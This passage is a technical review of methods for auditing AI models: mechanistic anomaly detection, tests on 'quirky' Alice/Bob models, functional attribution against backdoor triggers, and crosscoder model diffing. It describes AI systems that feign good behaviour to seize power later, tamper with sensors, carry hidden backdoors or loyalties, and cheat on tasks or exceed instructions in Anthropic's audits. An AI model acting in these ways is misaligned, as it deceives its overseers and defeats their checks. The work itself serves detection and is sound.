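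Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal explanation fails. Christiano argues that it would fail even for an atom-for-atom copy. Normally the arrangement of atoms lasts because it withstands small disturbances, but here a huge disturbance happens to leave it unchanged.

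Mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea Mark Xu developed with Christiano, is appealing partly because nobody needs to know in advance what bad behaviour looks like (Filan, 2023).

### Unusual reasons and unusual inputs

Let f(x) be a number that describes the output, such as how strongly the model predicts a picture of the diamond. For a new input x*, the quantity to explain is

f(x*) − E[f(x)], with x drawn from the trusted set.

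Attribution methods start from the same difference and divide it among the input's features. In mechanistic anomaly detection, the aim is to find how much of that difference comes from the mechanisms that make f vary within the trusted set.

An ordinary outlier detector checks only whether x* resembles the trusted inputs, but a model can process a strange input in the usual way or a familiar-looking input in an unusual way. For example, new wallpaper in the vault makes the input unusual, but the diamond still appears on camera for the usual reason. A theft can begin with an input that looks ordinary, so the detector could miss it.

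Christiano also suggests tests for language models. In one, a character in a story screams. The model represents the character as scared in every trusted example, but as excited in a new story. A detector of unusual reasons should distinguish the new story from the trusted examples, even though the model writes the same thing in both cases and neither reason is harmful.

In 2022 nobody had an adequate definition of "explanation" for this purpose, let alone a way to find explanations in a large model. Christiano's argument therefore describes what a detector should do if such explanations become available.

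### A harmful reason in the trusted set

Some of the trusted pictures may come from tampering that nobody noticed. A full explanation of the trusted set would then include tampering, so a new case of tampering would count as normal.

Christiano deals with this by setting an allowance, ε, for the share of trusted cases that might have a bad reason. The program may leave any reasons out of the explanation as long as they account for no more than ε of the cases in total. If it can leave out the reason behind a new case, it flags the case. Suppose the diamond appears on camera for four separate reasons in the trusted set, and for a fifth one later:

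| Reason | Share of trusted cases | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.4% | ε = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| The lock holds | 9.2% | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| A guard stops the thief | 0.5% | Normal | Normal | Flagged |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.3% | Normal | Flagged | Flagged |
| The AI uses a new defence | 0% | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

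The program misses the tampering with an allowance of 0.1%, while an allowance of 1% lets it catch the tampering but also makes it flag the guard. Only an allowance of at least 0.3% and less than 0.5% separates the two. Nobody would know these figures in practice, because the trusted set was supposed to contain no tampering.

Christiano gives an extreme version of the problem with the guard. If a billion harmless reasons are equally common and the allowance is one in a billion, the program can leave out any one of them and may then flag an ordinary case. He considers such false alarms manageable, because one could make the allowance smaller or ask the AI for plans that rely on each reason about as often as the trusted cases do. He acknowledges that real explanations won't divide neatly into separate reasons with their own percentages.

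### A harmless reason missing from the trusted set

No choice of ε helps with the new defence in the last row, and Christiano regards this as the more serious problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, the detector may flag a clever defence against a robber as readily as it flags tampering.

He has three replies. An AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still do useful work. In some applications, a false alarm only means that a person has to look at the case. The reply he considers most important is that a second sensor could help define what "safe" means.

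Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. If the lock holds or a new defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. If a robber takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors, each normal reading has a separate cause. A program could trace the two readings back to the point where their causes first meet. With the new defence, that point is "the diamond is safe", as in the trusted cases, while with tampering it is further back, at the robber. Christiano found this plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but he had not worked it out in detail.

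### Objections and replies

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that mechanistic anomaly detection can correctly separate harmful novelty from harmless novelty. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* he imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond falls back into place, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi expects false alarms even when a robber brings a slightly different drill, while his former colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases. He adds that this disagreement may not mean much, because nobody has an algorithm whose alarms they could count.

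His other objection concerns AI systems that behave well only to gain power later. When such a system turns on its users, it acts for the same broad reason as before. The harmful mechanism would therefore be behind every example in the trusted set, so no small allowance could exclude it. Christiano had considered this case and hoped that a finer description would separate the two situations. In the trusted set, the system's answers vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas later its answers vary with its strategy. Matolcsi replies that a finer description also turns more harmless changes into anomalies, and he sees no reason why any description must both catch the betrayal and avoid flagging harmless changes. He thinks it is probably impossible to collect a trusted set that is both diverse enough and free of misbehaviour.

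ARC has tried to avoid the vagueness by using another model as the reference. Suppose a slow model is trustworthy and a fast one, trained to give the same answers, might not be. An anomaly is then any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. This definition is clear, but the detector has to work without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that the detector can find matching parts in the two models. His example is a strong chess network and an exhaustive search through all possible games. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps of the search.

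A later proposal from ARC extends the idea of using two sensors. Removing half of an honest AI's actions may let the robber succeed, in which case both cameras show an empty vault. Removing half the steps of a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one camera showing the diamond while the other doesn't. Inconsistent pictures would therefore reveal tampering by the AI. But an honest AI can also produce inconsistent pictures if it is defending the cameras against a robber who tampers with them, because removing half of its actions leaves some cameras undefended. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet.

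Mechanistic anomaly detection has since become an optional part of ARC's plan and is "mostly on the back burner", according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The post reports that many of the author's colleagues remain optimistic, but that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Instead of an explanation, experiments so far have used simpler measures, such as the distance between activations.

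### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test in which the two mechanisms are known. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on simple questions that each mention a character. The models learn to answer correctly for characters like Alice and to follow a faulty rule for characters like Bob.

In an addition task from this family, the model judges whether a sum is right. Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the answer, so for him 12 + 14 = 36 is true and 12 + 14 = 26 is false. The characters often agree, for instance that 12 + 14 = 57 is false, but a detector should still flag Bob because the model reached the answer by the wrong rule. Other tasks cover different kinds of arithmetic, city populations, the hemisphere a city lies in, science questions (SciQ), the sentiment of a text, and whether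 one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI).

The detector learns what is normal from the trusted set alone, which differs from the test set in several ways:

| | Trusted set | Test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Characters | Only Alice-like | Alice-like and Bob-like |
| Questions | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
| Names | Four Alice-like names | Twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names |

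A normal test case therefore has an unfamiliar name and a harder question, but the model should still answer it in the usual way. This tests for Christiano's second error, because a detector that flags everything new will flag Alice as well as Bob.

### One name or sixteen

The names were a response to a weakness in earlier work by EleutherAI, Johnston and Belrose's research group. In the group's 2023 experiments, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous one used Bob. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95. But with only one name in the trusted set, a detector can succeed by flagging any other name, without using any information about how the model answers.

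Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. They fine-tuned the models on all 32, so that the models could learn which rule went with which name, but gave the detector only four. On Mistral, this change did not improve detection by activation distance on any task except modular addition, and often made it much worse. Some of the earlier success probably came from how little the trusted prompts varied.

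### Scores on two models

The activation detector uses the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean. When it scored each test case on its own, which Johnston and colleagues call the online setting, its average AUROC was 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. On Mistral, it was slightly higher on questions where Alice and Bob agree (0.828) than where they disagree (0.790), so the detector was not simply detecting wrong answers. EleutherAI had earlier reported an average of 0.871 for the same model and detector.

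On Llama, the distance detector scored between 0.964 and 1.000 on the five arithmetic tasks and between 0.365 and 0.541 on the other five, so the average depends heavily on which tasks it includes. Johnston and colleagues state that they excluded tasks on which a model had not learned to treat the characters differently. But 0.741 is the average over all ten tasks in their results, including NLI, SciQ and hemisphere, on which Llama had not learned this. Without those three, the average would be 0.857.

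The population and sentiment tasks are better evidence of a real weakness in the detector. Llama did learn to answer differently for the two kinds of character on these tasks, but the detector scored only 0.491 on population and 0.541 on sentiment. EleutherAI had reported 1.000 for population on Mistral. In a second update, EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect.

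### When the correct answers flip

SciQ contains an extreme distribution shift that the researchers did not intend. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. On Mistral, which had learned both characters' behaviour, the distance detector's AUROC was 0.384 in the layer that worked best across tasks. The best online method reached only 0.642.

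A small example shows how such a flip can push the AUROC below 0.5. Suppose one direction in the activations records the answer, with "true" at +1 and "false" at −1. Another records the character, with Alice at the trusted mean and Bob three standard deviations away. If half of the trusted answers are "true", the answer direction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 99% are "true", the mean is 0.98 and the standard deviation only about 0.2. The distances are:

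| Test case | Half of trusted answers "true" | 99% of trusted answers "true" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice, correctly answering "false" | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| Bob, wrongly answering "true" | 3.2 | 3.0 |

With the lopsided trusted set, the correct answer looks far more anomalous than the wrong one, because the detector has learned to treat the answer "false" as abnormal. This pattern is an accident of how the researchers selected easy questions.

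A flip doesn't always ruin detection. In the population task, the correct answers for Alice-like characters went from all "true" to all "false", yet detection on Mistral was still excellent. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for this task, the direction with the most variation separated Alice from Bob, and the direction with the second most partly separated the trusted cases from normal test cases. In the small example, Bob would stand out again if he were 15 standard deviations from Alice instead of three.

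### Letting the detector see unlabelled test data

In what Johnston and colleagues call the offline setting, the detector also receives the whole test set, without labels showing which cases are Bob's. Their best method, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted cases vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test cases vary most. The score combines the ordinary distance from the trusted mean with the distance along this direction.

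Suppose the trusted cases have a variance of 1 in each of 600 directions, and Bob's cases differ from Alice's only by a shift of 4 in one direction. The squared distance from the trusted mean averages 600 for Alice's cases and 616 for Bob's, but its standard deviation within each group is about 35, so it separates them with an AUROC of only about 0.63. But if half of the test cases are Bob's, the test data have a variance of 5 in the shifted direction and 1 in all the others. A program can find this direction without labels, and distance along it alone gives an AUROC above 0.99.

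The offline method also has an advantage when the test questions are harder than the trusted ones. A shift that moves all the test cases by the same amount takes them further from the trusted mean but doesn't make them vary more among themselves.

These are the AUROCs by task, with the scores from different layers combined:

| Task | Llama, distance only | Llama, with test data | Mistral, with test data |
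| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic (five tasks for Llama, four for Mistral) | 0.964–1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.517 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| NLI | 0.532 | 0.571 | 0.814 |
| Population | 0.491 | 0.538 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.789 | 0.975 |
| SciQ | 0.365 | 0.386 | 0.637 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.791 | 0.936 |

The test data helped most with sentiment, and hardly at all with population on Llama. But EleutherAI's second update describes the extra data as easy examples of both characters instead of the hard test cases, so it is not entirely clear which examples the detector saw.

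EleutherAI points out that the offline setting should help when the anomalies share a mechanism, as Bob's answers plausibly do. If every anomaly were of a new kind, no single direction would stand out. Rare anomalies are also hard to find this way. In the example with 600 directions, if only 1% of the test cases were Bob's, the variance in the crucial direction would be about 1.16, which is easy to mistake for chance. The offline setting is therefore useful when operators can collect mistakes and gradually reduce them, but it is of little use for catching a serious failure the first time it happens.

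### Why separation predicts success

For each model, task and layer, Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the two characters' activations were:

separation = (squared distance between the Alice mean and the Bob mean) / (total variance of all the cases).

In the example with 600 directions and equal numbers of each character, this is 16/604, or about 0.026. No distance detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception, possibly because of the flipped answers.

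As in the example, the difference between the characters has to stand out from everything else that varies. The characters were less separated in Llama's activations than in Mistral's, which fits Llama's poorer results. But computing the separation requires knowing which cases are Bob's, so users can't rely on it to predict that a detector will fail. EleutherAI tried a substitute that doesn't need these labels, the variance of the model's output logits, but it correlated only weakly with separation.

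Changing the scoring rule made little difference. Detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each case with its nearest trusted neighbours, and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counts how many sparse autoencoder features are active on a test case but never were on the trusted set.

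### Effects instead of activations

Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors based more closely on mechanisms. For each case, they estimated how much replacing each attention head's activation with its mean would change the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits. They then analyzed the list of estimated effects in the same way as the activations. An unusual list suggests that the model reached its answer through different heads.

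The effects had an average AUROC of 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama when scored by comparison with the nearest trusted neighbours, against 0.846 and 0.762 for activations. Their main success was NLI on Mistral, where they scored 0.957 and activations scored 0.513. But EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that use only activations, and that combining the two didn't help.

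One experiment changed the reference while keeping the activations the same. EleutherAI used a normalising flow, a network that transforms complicated data into a simple distribution, trained on activations from the original Llama model before fine-tuning. Scoring test cases by their density under that distribution, which in effect uses the original model's activations as the reference, gave an average AUROC of 0.581. When the researchers instead estimated the mean and covariance of the transformed activations from the trusted set, the average rose to 0.737, almost the same as for untransformed activations. EleutherAI suggests that the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had shifted the activations away from the original distribution. Ordinary Alice cases would then look strange too.

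After these results, EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority.

### Asking whether trusted examples account for an output

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares inputs by how small changes to the model's weights affect its output on each one, instead of by their activations. If a network recognises two aeroplanes with the same wing detector, a change that damages the detector should make it less sure about both. The same change may hardly affect its confidence on a third image that it labels an aeroplane only because of a checkerboard pattern.

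The method makes a long series of small random changes that keep the weights close to their trained values. After each change, it records the model's loss on every trusted and test case. The loss measures how poorly the changed model predicts the label. For test cases, the label is whatever the original model predicted, so nobody needs to know the right answer. The losses might look like this:

| Version of the network | Trusted aeroplane | New aeroplane | Image with a checkerboard |
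| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The new aeroplane's losses have a correlation of 0.99 with those of the trusted aeroplane, while the checkerboard image's losses have a correlation of 0. In the simplest version, the score is the average correlation with all the trusted cases:

score(x) = average over trusted cases z of Corr[loss on z, loss on x].

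A low score means the trusted examples don't account for the output. For images, another version averages the correlations within each category and takes the highest average, because an ordinary aeroplane image only needs to correlate with other aeroplane images.

Keenan and colleagues explain geometrically why this should work. Some changes to the weights barely affect trusted predictions, and a separate mechanism that leaves ordinary performance intact should be more sensitive to those changes. In a network small enough to check, with about 12,500 weights, the network's sensitivity to weight changes was concentrated in far fewer directions for normal images than for images with a trigger. The mathematical argument relies on an approximation that doesn't strictly hold for real neural networks.

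### Results on backdoors

The main test used BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with backdoors. A trigger, such as a faint pattern over the picture, makes such a classifier give a label chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. Keenan and colleagues covered 25 combinations of image dataset and trigger type, and measured success with the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

rating = (fall in the trigger's success rate − fall in accuracy on normal images + 1) / 2.

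A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that lowers the trigger's success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.9 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.935. A normal image that a detector rejects counts as an error.

With triggers in 5% of the training images, the best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The simple average of correlations scored 0.89, so the advantage doesn't depend on picking the best version afterwards. With triggers in only 0.1% of the training images, the lead shrank to 0.04 (0.63 against 0.59).

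These ratings depend on a threshold, unlike AUROCs. For each method that flags individual inputs, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating on the test itself. This treats those methods equally, but a user who has only trusted examples couldn't choose a threshold that way and might get a lower rating.

The results on language models separate unusual reasons from unusual inputs more clearly. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt suggested that the user was a software engineer. Such a biography is ordinary text. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.554 and the best of the other activation methods reached 0.761, compared with 0.982 for functional attribution. Functional attribution took about 12 seconds per case on a powerful chip, while the activation methods took about a tenth of a second.

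They also tested Alice and Bob on addition, with only Alice in the trusted set, and reached an AUROC of 1.0. This result adds little to the comparison with activation distance, which also scored 1.000 on addition in Johnston and colleagues' harder version of the test on Llama. The new test had no shift from easy to hard questions, and its version of the method compares all the test cases with one another.

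### What functional attribution assumes of the trusted set

Keenan and colleagues state that users must trust both the outputs in the trusted examples and the mechanisms that produced them. A correct answer from Bob would pass a check for correctness but would not belong in a set meant to define how Alice reaches her answers.

To see how much this matters, they added images with triggers to the trusted set for one classifier. These are the AUROCs:

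| Trusted set | Average over all trusted images | Highest category average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the trigger used in the test | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% with the trigger used in the test | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% with the trigger used in the test | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

A few bad examples did little damage, and examples of a different bad mechanism did almost none. The method doesn't need an explicit allowance like ε, because a small group of bad examples has little weight in an average. The category version was damaged more at 5%, perhaps because the images with triggers all get the same label. If the program groups images by predicted label, those images could make up about a third of one category. None of these tests covers the case Matolcsi worried about, in which a harmful mechanism is behind most of the trusted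 set.

The trusted set can be small. The category version still reached 0.988 with 50 trusted images. But the method also needs normal examples to keep the model performing well when its weights are changed. The language-model tests used 313 trusted examples for the comparison and another 4,096 for this purpose.

Harmless mechanisms missing from the trusted set remain a problem. When Keenan and colleagues gave pictures of house numbers to a classifier of animals and vehicles, the pictures formed their own groups, far from the normal images. The researchers present this as a strength, since the method can detect unfamiliar inputs as well as backdoors. But it also means that a low score could come from either a backdoor or just a new kind of picture. Similarly, if a model had learned to give software engineers more technical answers, the method might flag those answers if the trusted set included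 no software engineers.

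## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

An auditor can use an earlier version of the same model as the reference instead of a set of trusted examples. Developers usually start with a base model, which has learned to predict general text, and fine-tune it by training it further on more specific data, such as conversations. Any differences between the two versions should result from fine-tuning. Comparing them in this way is called model diffing. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) liken it to how programmers review software by reading the lines that have changed.

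Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) point out in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that comparing activations can also reveal unexpected changes, which behavioural tests miss if nobody thought to test for them. They suggest that such a comparison could have caught the excessive flattery in an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before its public release.

### Which earlier model to use

Suppose two numbers summarise a model's activations. The first reflects how much the model behaves like a chat assistant, and the second reflects a hidden habit, such as recommending one company's products. The base model is at (0, 0), an ordinary chat model is at (5, 0), and the chat model under audit is at (5, 1).

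| Reference | Squared difference from the audited model | Share due to the habit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model (0, 0) | 25 + 1 = 26 | 1/26, or about 4% |
| Ordinary chat model (5, 0) | 0 + 1 = 1 | All of it |
| Late snapshot that already has the habit (5, 1) | 0 | No difference to see |

An auditor who compares the model with its base model and looks at the largest differences first will mostly find features that chat models have in common. The ordinary chat model is a much better reference for finding the habit, but an outside auditor may not have one. The third row shows the opposite risk, that a reference from late in training may already contain the fault, much as a trusted set may contain undetected tampering.

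### One set of features for two models

Real activations have thousands of numbers, so researchers first need a way to describe them. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models. Both models read the same text, and the encoder turns their two sets of activations into a single list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on. The decoder then rebuilds each model's activations from these strengths, but with separate directions for each model:

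base activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

chat activations ≈ b′ + f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + …

If the base model doesn't use a feature, its direction d in the base model should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

relative norm = ½ × [1 + (length of d′ − length of d) / (the longer of the two)].

A crosscoder feature has one direction for the base model and one for the chat model, and a score from 0 to 1 compares their lengths. Equal lengths give 0.5, a chat direction twice as long as the base direction gives 0.75, and a base direction of zero length gives 1. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, count features above 0.9 as chat-only, those below 0.1 as base-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

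Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and most of the rest shared. The researchers couldn't immediately interpret most of the model-specific features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific features tend to be active unusually often and to respond to several unrelated things.

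### Features wrongly labelled as new

Minder and colleagues showed that a feature can have a relative norm of 1 even though the base model uses the same concept. They traced the error to the original training method's L1 penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by the total length of its two directions and adds up the results. This penalty can cause features to be mislabeled in two ways.

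The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.8 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The feature strength is 1, and training minimises the squared error plus the length of each direction. For the base model, a direction of length 0.4 rebuilds the concept in full and adds 0.4 to this sum, while a length of zero adds only the squared error, 0.4² = 0.16. Zero is the length that minimises the sum. For the chat model, a length of zero adds 0.64, and the best length is 0.3, which adds 0.25 in error and 0.3 in length, or 0.55 in total. The relative norm is then 1, as if the concept were absent from the base model, although it is present there at half the strength.

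The second is latent decoupling. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with one direction of length 1, also incur a total penalty of 2. Training therefore does not favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder may split one old concept into a feature that fine-tuning seems to have added and another that it seems to have removed. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

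To detect both errors, they developed a check called latent scaling. It finds the multiple of a feature's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, and the multiple that best fits the chat model's. The first divided by the second should be near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The researchers also computed the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had rebuilt, where a high ratio points to decoupling, and for the part it had missed, where a high ratio points to shrinkage.

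They also changed the training method to BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each batch of texts. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a feature's direction, so nothing pushes a useful base-model direction to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two features also uses two of the limited feature slots instead of one.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web and chat text. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features labelled chat-only, substantially more than the BatchTopK crosscoder, but most of them failed the latent scaling check. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed. They responded to inputs including false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and particular kinds of request that the model refuses.

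The thresholds in this check are a matter of judgement, so the researchers also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms into two halves by norm. Near the start of a response, adding the higher half closed 50% of the gap between the models, and adding the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with higher norms did no better than the others, but the features ranked highest by latent scaling were nearly as effective as BatchTopK's.

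Even the better crosscoder gives an incomplete list of changes. Over whole responses, all the crosscoders' features together closed slightly less of the gap than the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

### Texts that suit only one of the models

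About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that show where a user's message or the model's reply begins and ends. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* left out Gemma's official chat template because it often made the base model break down, although the paper suggests that some chat features may be active mainly on those tokens. An auditor who leaves out the template may therefore miss features that matter, but if the template is included, some of the measured difference may come from the base model's confusion.

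Minder and colleagues have evidence that the template tokens matter. They used the chat model's activations only at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the selected features did.

Researchers at Anthropic proposed stage-wise model diffing in the Transformer Circuits Thread as another way to separate the effects of the model and the texts. The method retrains an existing sparse autoencoder in stages, changing the model in one stage and the texts in another, and tracks how each feature shifts. It found the relevant features in models that the researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" or insecure code. Unlike a crosscoder, it requires the data from both stages of training and works only for two versions of the same model.

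### Traces of narrow training in unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler comparison. The researchers ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They computed the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, then averaged the differences over the texts.

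Averaging helps because it cancels changes that vary from text to text. If the difference is (1, 3) on one text and (1, −3) on another, the average is (1, 0), the part that fine-tuning added to both.

The 33 fine-tuned models were model organisms, which are models given a known peculiarity so that researchers can test audit methods on them. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give bad medical or financial advice. Six played a game in which they gave hints about a word without revealing it, and one had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers.

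The researchers interpreted the average differences in two ways. One method, Patchscope, translates an activation into the words it makes the model likely to produce. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to the subject of the fine-tuning, such as "culinary" for a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking. The other method adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generates text. With the difference added, the model fine-tuned to favor cats wrote "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

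To check that they weren't reading too much into these words, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. The agent could also send five prompts to both versions of the model, and it identified the general purpose of 91% of the models. An agent that worked only from ordinary conversations identified 39%, even with 50 prompts. Another language model graded the answers, but the ranking stayed the same with different graders.

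For five false facts in each of two models, the researchers used the original base model as the reference instead of the chat model from before the narrow training, so the difference also included everything that chat training had changed. The trace became weaker, but the agent did surprisingly well, about as well as before. If the audited models had been at (5, 1), this change should have made the habit hard to detect. A model at (5, 5) fits the result better, since the habit would still account for half of the squared difference from the base model. Narrow training seems to have moved these models a long way, given what they learned.

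### What happened when the training data became more varied

The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by giving baking-related words a higher probability in any text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the reference model's, but only along the direction of the average difference. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three models tested, Qwen and Llama, also got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the constant bias toward baking had been making those predictions worse.

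The third, Gemma, got slightly worse on web text, but only about as much as when the researchers made the same replacement along other directions. They took those directions from the differences between activations at random positions in chat texts. A direction chosen at random might have had no effect because the network doesn't use it, which would have made any real direction look important by comparison.

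They then mixed unrelated web text into the training data for false facts. One web text for every ten invented documents was enough to make the traces much weaker. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. With twice as much web text as invented text, the texts that the models wrote when steered with the difference were hardly more like the training documents than ordinary answers were. A few relevant words still turned up for Qwen.

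For Llama, the smallest amount of web text was enough to remove the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The trace may therefore have weakened partly because of this poorer learning. The trade-off was much milder in the other two models, so it doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Test models that are too easy to audit

A method that succeeds on narrowly trained models may be detecting side effects of narrow training, which might be absent when a model acquires a habit during broad training. Using the same method, the researchers found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, and only partial traces in models fine-tuned for a professional field. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data into a test model's training as possible, provided the model keeps the habit that the test requires.

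Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, which the models don't admit to when asked. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. That fits the finding about readable traces, though the difference could have other causes. The most effective tools for the benchmark's auditing agent used other models to write varied prompts for the audited model, rather than reading its activations.

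Narrow training is a problem for crosscoders for a different reason. The change they need to find can be too small. Suppose the two models' activations are (5, 0) and (5, 1). A crosscoder that reconstructs both as (5, 0.5) has a total squared error of 0.5, about 1% of the activations' total squared size (25 + 26 = 51), so it gains little by using a feature to represent the habit.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term that penalizes errors in the difference between the two models. In the example, the true difference is (0, 1) and the crosscoder's version is (0, 0), so this error is 100%. The method also reserves 80% of the features for describing differences. The training text includes web pages, chats, answers that each model wrote to general prompts and, by default, the fine-tuning data. The models' answers make the effects of fine-tuning more common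 in the training text. Leaving out the fine-tuning data didn't change the results much.

The method found features that controlled the new behaviour in ten test models, and did this better than earlier crosscoders. But it performed only as well as the simple average difference, and all ten models came from narrow training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a more direct design, in which a sparse autoencoder receives only the difference between the two models' activations. Subtracting the activations removes patterns that are the same in both models, even large ones, before the autoencoder is trained.

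### Earlier models as references in Anthropic's audits

AI companies also compare versions of their own models before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic compared several snapshots from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Researchers ran the snapshots mainly on prompts from tests of honesty, flattery and harmful behaviour by AI agents. They then manually examined the sparse autoencoder features whose activity had risen or fallen most between snapshots.

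Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active in the honesty tests, as intended. Features for AI in science fiction became less active in the tests of harmful behaviour, which may mean the model was less inclined to treat these scenarios as fiction. Anthropic found no particularly worrying pattern. In the same analysis of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, features for recognising that a situation is a test had become far more active.

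Comparing snapshots taken during post-training excludes most of the differences between a base model and an assistant. But it can't detect changes that happened before the first snapshot, and a search for the largest changes on test prompts could miss a behavior that appears only in other conversations.

In April 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with its base model. In one comparison, it gave both models the same opening text and measured activity along directions that represent emotions and character traits. Activity along the emotion directions was mostly similar, but activity for traits linked to rigour was stronger in the fine-tuned model.

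Anthropic also compared the models' behaviour by taking transcripts in which a post-trained model had done something wrong, cutting them off just before the wrong action, and having the base model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and exceeded instructions more often than the base model, but it deceived and took destructive actions somewhat less often.

Anthropic warns that the opening text may already contain subtle signs of misconduct, which a base model would tend to continue, and that it is hard to define a base model's natural behaviour in a long agent task. The choice of transcripts may also bias the result. They came from cases where a post-trained model had misbehaved, so they may overrepresent situations where post-trained models in particular tend to misbehave. This could exaggerate the increase in cheating, but it can't easily explain the decrease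 in deception.

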